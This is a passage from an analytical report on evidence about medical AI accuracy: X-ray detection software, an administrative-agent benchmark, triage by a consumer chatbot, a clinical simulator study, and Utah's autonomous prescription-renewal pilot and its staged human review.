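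Accuracy also varies widely between products at a single hospital. In Sheffield, Maiter and colleagues ran seven products on the chest X-rays of the same 5,235 patients, 72 of whom had a lung cancer visible on the image. Sensitivity for cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4% (Hall, 2026, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*). All seven had a CE mark, and they included Qure.ai's qXR, which LungIMPACT used, and a product from Oxipit. For the product with the lowest rate of correct flags, only 1.5% of the X-rays marked as suspicious showed cancer. Because 1.4% of all the patients had a visible cancer, a flag from that product gave a doctor almost no information.

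The makers defined their output categories differently, which may account for some of the spread in the products' results. All the images came from one hospital and one X-ray system, so the comparison can't show how much each product's results would vary between sites. But the comparison is still a good reason not to treat one certified product's results as evidence for another's.

A model can also perform worse at a new hospital when the patients differ. RSNA's *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models* describes a study in which lung cancer prediction models often fell short outside the clinical settings where they were developed, especially for biopsied nodules. The suggested remedies include tuning on local patients and correcting for differences between scanners. Andersen and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, advise hospitals to learn how common and how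 severe disease is among their patients, and add that a site may need to change the threshold after installation. A hospital can't easily do that if the maker has fixed the threshold.

A hospital needs thousands of X-rays to measure a product's sensitivity precisely. A product that finds 56 of Sheffield's 72 cancers has a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of roughly 67% to 86%. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points either way would take about 250 cancers, or about 18,000 X-rays at Sheffield's rate. A few hundred X-rays are enough to check specificity, because nearly all the patients are free of cancer. Small hospitals could pool their cases, though a pooled result might hide a problem with one hospital's scanner.

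Coding software also has to fit local payers' rules and coders' habits, and a shadow period like Geisinger's tests it against both.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Software that passes difficult cases to a person leaves its accuracy on those cases unmeasured. Suppose it finishes a share c of cases and gets a share a of them right. If it had to answer every case, its overall accuracy could be anywhere between

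ca and ca + (1 − c),

depending on whether it got all the remaining cases wrong or all of them right. For radiology coding with 92% coverage and 95% accuracy, the range is narrow, from 87% to 95%. In the UK audit of ChestLink, the software cleared 11.9% of X-rays, and 99.85% of those had no clinically significant abnormality. Its accuracy on all X-rays could therefore be anywhere from 12% to almost 100%. The excellent result on plainly normal X-rays leaves its ability to read the others almost entirely open.

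Researchers in Cleveland tested Qure.ai's nodule software, qXR-LN, on a deliberately hard set of X-rays. The images came from patients who later turned out to have lung cancer, and the original reader had reported no nodule on them. The software detected 26.7%, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). In LungIMPACT, the company's qXR had classed the X-ray as abnormal in 90% of cancer cases. The figures aren't directly comparable, because any abnormality counted in LungIMPACT, and the Cleveland X-rays were more than three years old. Still, a product's measured performance can change a lot when the cases that people find easy are removed.

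The Cleveland result may nevertheless be useful. The original readers had reported none of these nodules, so each detection could have been a chance to find a cancer earlier, and some of the tumours may have been impossible to see. The hospital would also need to know how many healthy people the software would wrongly mark, which can't be measured on a set made up entirely of future cancer patients.

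Inpatient coding also needs a separate test. AKASA's comparison did test inpatient stays directly, though it probably left out many of the hardest ones.

### From coding to other office work

Prior authorization, which means getting an insurer's approval before a scan or treatment, uses the same diagnosis and procedure codes as billing. It also involves several computer systems that don't share information. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can operate simulated versions of a hospital record system, two insurers' websites and a fax portal as a clerk would. Its 135 tasks, designed with healthcare administrators, include 60 on prior authorization, 60 on denied claims and 15 on orders for medical equipment.

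In the results from April 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's own computer-use tools, completed 36.3% of the tasks. Agents did much better on individual steps. GPT-5.4 had the highest score there, with 82.8% of 1,698 subtasks correct. A task has an average of 12.6 subtasks and counts as complete only if the agent gets every one right. If errors fell at random, a rate of 82.8% per step would complete only about

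0.828^12.6 = 9%

of tasks. The best agent did four times as well as that, so its errors must have been concentrated in some tasks. To complete 95% of tasks with random errors, an agent would have to get about 99.6% of the steps right.

*The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to process an order for a feeding pump. The patient's chart contains the required record of a face-to-face evaluation, but the record is more than six months old, which makes the order invalid. The agent should stop and write down why. Many agents could read the date but continued with the order, and some tried to fax the incomplete paperwork. Agents also lost track of facts they had found earlier, and often avoided downloading a file from one system and attaching it in another.

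The simulation had no logins or session timeouts, which made it easier than real work in that respect, but the marking may have been too harsh. GPT-5.4 marked 521 of the subtasks, about four per task, and a check of 60 of its marks found 93.3% agreement. If every disagreement were a correct answer marked wrong, a flawless agent would still fail about 23% of tasks. Marking errors on that scale can't explain a completion rate of only 36%, but they could make progress look slower than it is as agents get close to completing every task.

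Bedi and colleagues also trained an open-source model on just 100 tasks. Its success rate on tasks it hadn't seen rose by 23 percentage points, putting it ahead of the best commercial agent in that test, so much of the earlier failure came from a lack of training on this kind of work. However, the new tasks used the same simulated systems, and the model could still fail on an insurer's real website. The commercial scores are from spring 2026, and newer models may do better without special training.

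### From office work to diagnosis

Advising a patient on how urgently to seek care requires medical judgement that billing rules don't provide. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and compared its 960 answers with the urgency that physicians had assigned. For true emergencies, 52% of its answers recommended care that was not urgent enough.

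OpenAI's product recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within a day or two. This is a serious failure for a product that people use without a clinician. The exact failure rate is less certain than 960 answers would suggest, because variants of one case are likely to get similar answers and only some of the 60 cases were emergencies. The result also applies only to the version available in early 2026, since OpenAI can change the underlying model.

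Such results can go out of date quickly, as scores on difficult scans show. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), by Datta and colleagues, tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 expert-level cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best general model, GPT-5, 30%. About two months later, in November 2025, the same group reported 51% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, higher than the trainees' score. Both models are now around a year old, so neither score is a fair measure of current models.

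General models can do badly even on tasks that specialized software handles routinely. Researchers at Kobe University tested six vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 247 chest X-rays without training them for the task. According to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*, sensitivity for nodules ranged from under 1% to 27%. The model SimonMed tested was also a vision-language model, but it had been trained on millions of chest X-rays and found 62.6% of nodules even before local tuning. The test images differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that specialized training matters more here than the type of model.

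### Treating simulated emergency patients

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) also provides evidence that a general model can manage a case from start to finish. The researchers connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a simulator that medical students use. The model had 20 minutes to question a virtual patient, order tests, look at scans, listen to the lungs and give treatment while the patient's condition changed. It played each of four cases 60 times, and the researchers compared its runs with 14,691 student runs. The table covers the three emergency-room cases: pneumonia, stroke and heart failure.

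| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Correct diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Recommended conversation with the patient | 22% | 62% |

The first row understates the model's lead because most students played the stroke case, which was the easiest to complete. With the three cases weighted equally, the students' completion rate is 75%.

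Of the students' 1,564 unsuccessful runs, 1,452 ran out of time and only 112 ended in a critical mistake. Students had to find each action in nested menus, while a control program pressed the buttons for the model. The one emergency physician in the comparison also ran out of time on the heart-failure case, after spending most of it in the menus. The model's higher completion rate is therefore weak evidence that it has better medical judgement than a student. It is still good evidence that the model could choose a long series of sensible actions and put them in order, which no coding or triage system has to do.

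The pneumonia patient, who resembled the man with the cough, was a 58-year-old with fever, a cough and three days of chest pain. Gemini completed this case in 88% of runs, compared with 78% for students. But it chose the correct diagnosis in only 55% of runs, compared with 94% for students, because it often picked sepsis instead. Its rationale, that the patient had sepsis caused by pneumonia, is medically defensible, and in the run that the researchers describe in detail it gave the antibiotics, oxygen and fluids he needed. The distinction would matter more to a payer, because naming sepsis as the principal diagnosis would move the stay to a different DRG.

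Meincke and colleagues also conclude that the model's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time, but their test can't establish this. Good calibration would be very useful, because a hospital could let the system act alone when its confidence was high. The researchers grouped the model's estimates by the probability it gave to the true diagnosis, and found that the model was always right when this exceeded 60%. Any diagnosis with a probability above 50% must be the model's first choice, so this result would hold whether or not the model was well calibrated. A proper test would group the estimates by the model's confidence in its first choice, whether or not that choice was right.

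The simulator also had only four cases, and each ended with a choice among four diagnoses. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a trial with real patients, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, but clinicians stayed in charge. Some clinicians had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, but patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

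OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, helped to run that study. The result supports using a general model to check clinicians' work. A trial could justify removing the clinician only if it let the model act alone and then followed the patients, since better performance at one step may not improve their health. In LungIMPACT, for example, reports were faster but patients were not diagnosed sooner.

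### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI software from the company Doctronic makes a clinical decision autonomously, renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws don't ordinarily let an AI program do this, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

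The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software can renew a medicine only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, and only for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients first confirm that they are in Utah. The software then reviews their prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

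Human review is supposed to shrink in stages. Physicians check the output before it takes effect for the first 250 patients and after it takes effect for the next 1,000, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions per medication class.

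A separate threshold for each drug class would protect much better against an error that affects only one kind of drug. If 250 patients were spread over 192 drugs, there would be little more than one case per drug on average, and rarely prescribed drugs might have none. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% by the 3/n rule. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous renewals, the limit would be 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000 renewals.

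In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who judged 69% of these referrals appropriate, TechTarget reports.

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | 193 | 87 |

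The 87 unnecessary referrals took up physicians' time. The 65 disputed renewals are more worrying, because without review they would have gone to the pharmacy. A disputed renewal isn't necessarily dangerous, since a physician might simply prefer a shorter supply or a check-up first. But physicians disputed about one renewal in 11, which is far too many to leave unexplained before removing the reviewer. Before the launch, Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of urgent-care cases. Agreement was lower for renewals, so high agreement on one task may not carry over to another, even one that sounds simpler.

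The 91% agreement rate also needs outside confirmation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements and that the sample was small. If the physicians saw the software's recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have raised the rate. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to fully automate the process soon. The software was therefore not yet autonomous by this report's definition. The five people overseeing the programme are AI specialists, and none is a doctor. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The board's head said he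 and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news.

Prescription renewals have some of the features that made billing a candidate for automation. They are frequent and repetitive, and a clinician has already chosen the drug. But a wrong renewal can be hard to notice. Some blood-pressure drugs require occasional kidney tests, and a patient whose kidneys are getting worse may feel well and honestly report no symptoms. Limiting the supply to 30 days would shorten such a mistake. Running out of medicine is also dangerous, and that may happen to a patient who can't get an appointment. A fair trial would compare the software with the care Utah patients would otherwise get, and count missed doses as well as harmful renewals.

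### What success on narrow tasks leaves open

Success at a narrow task doesn't show whether a system has general medical competence. A narrow classifier and a model that could pass as a good physician would give a routine X-ray report the same code, so another million unreviewed bills wouldn't help a hospital tell them apart. The absence of unsupervised diagnosis and treatment in hospitals is equally poor evidence that software couldn't do the work. Laws forbid some of it, and hospitals would be reckless to try the rest before anyone had run the trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance in the simulator suggests that at least one general model had abilities no billing or triage deployment would have revealed. ChatGPT Health's mistakes on emergencies show that it would be unsafe to assume every product has such abilities.
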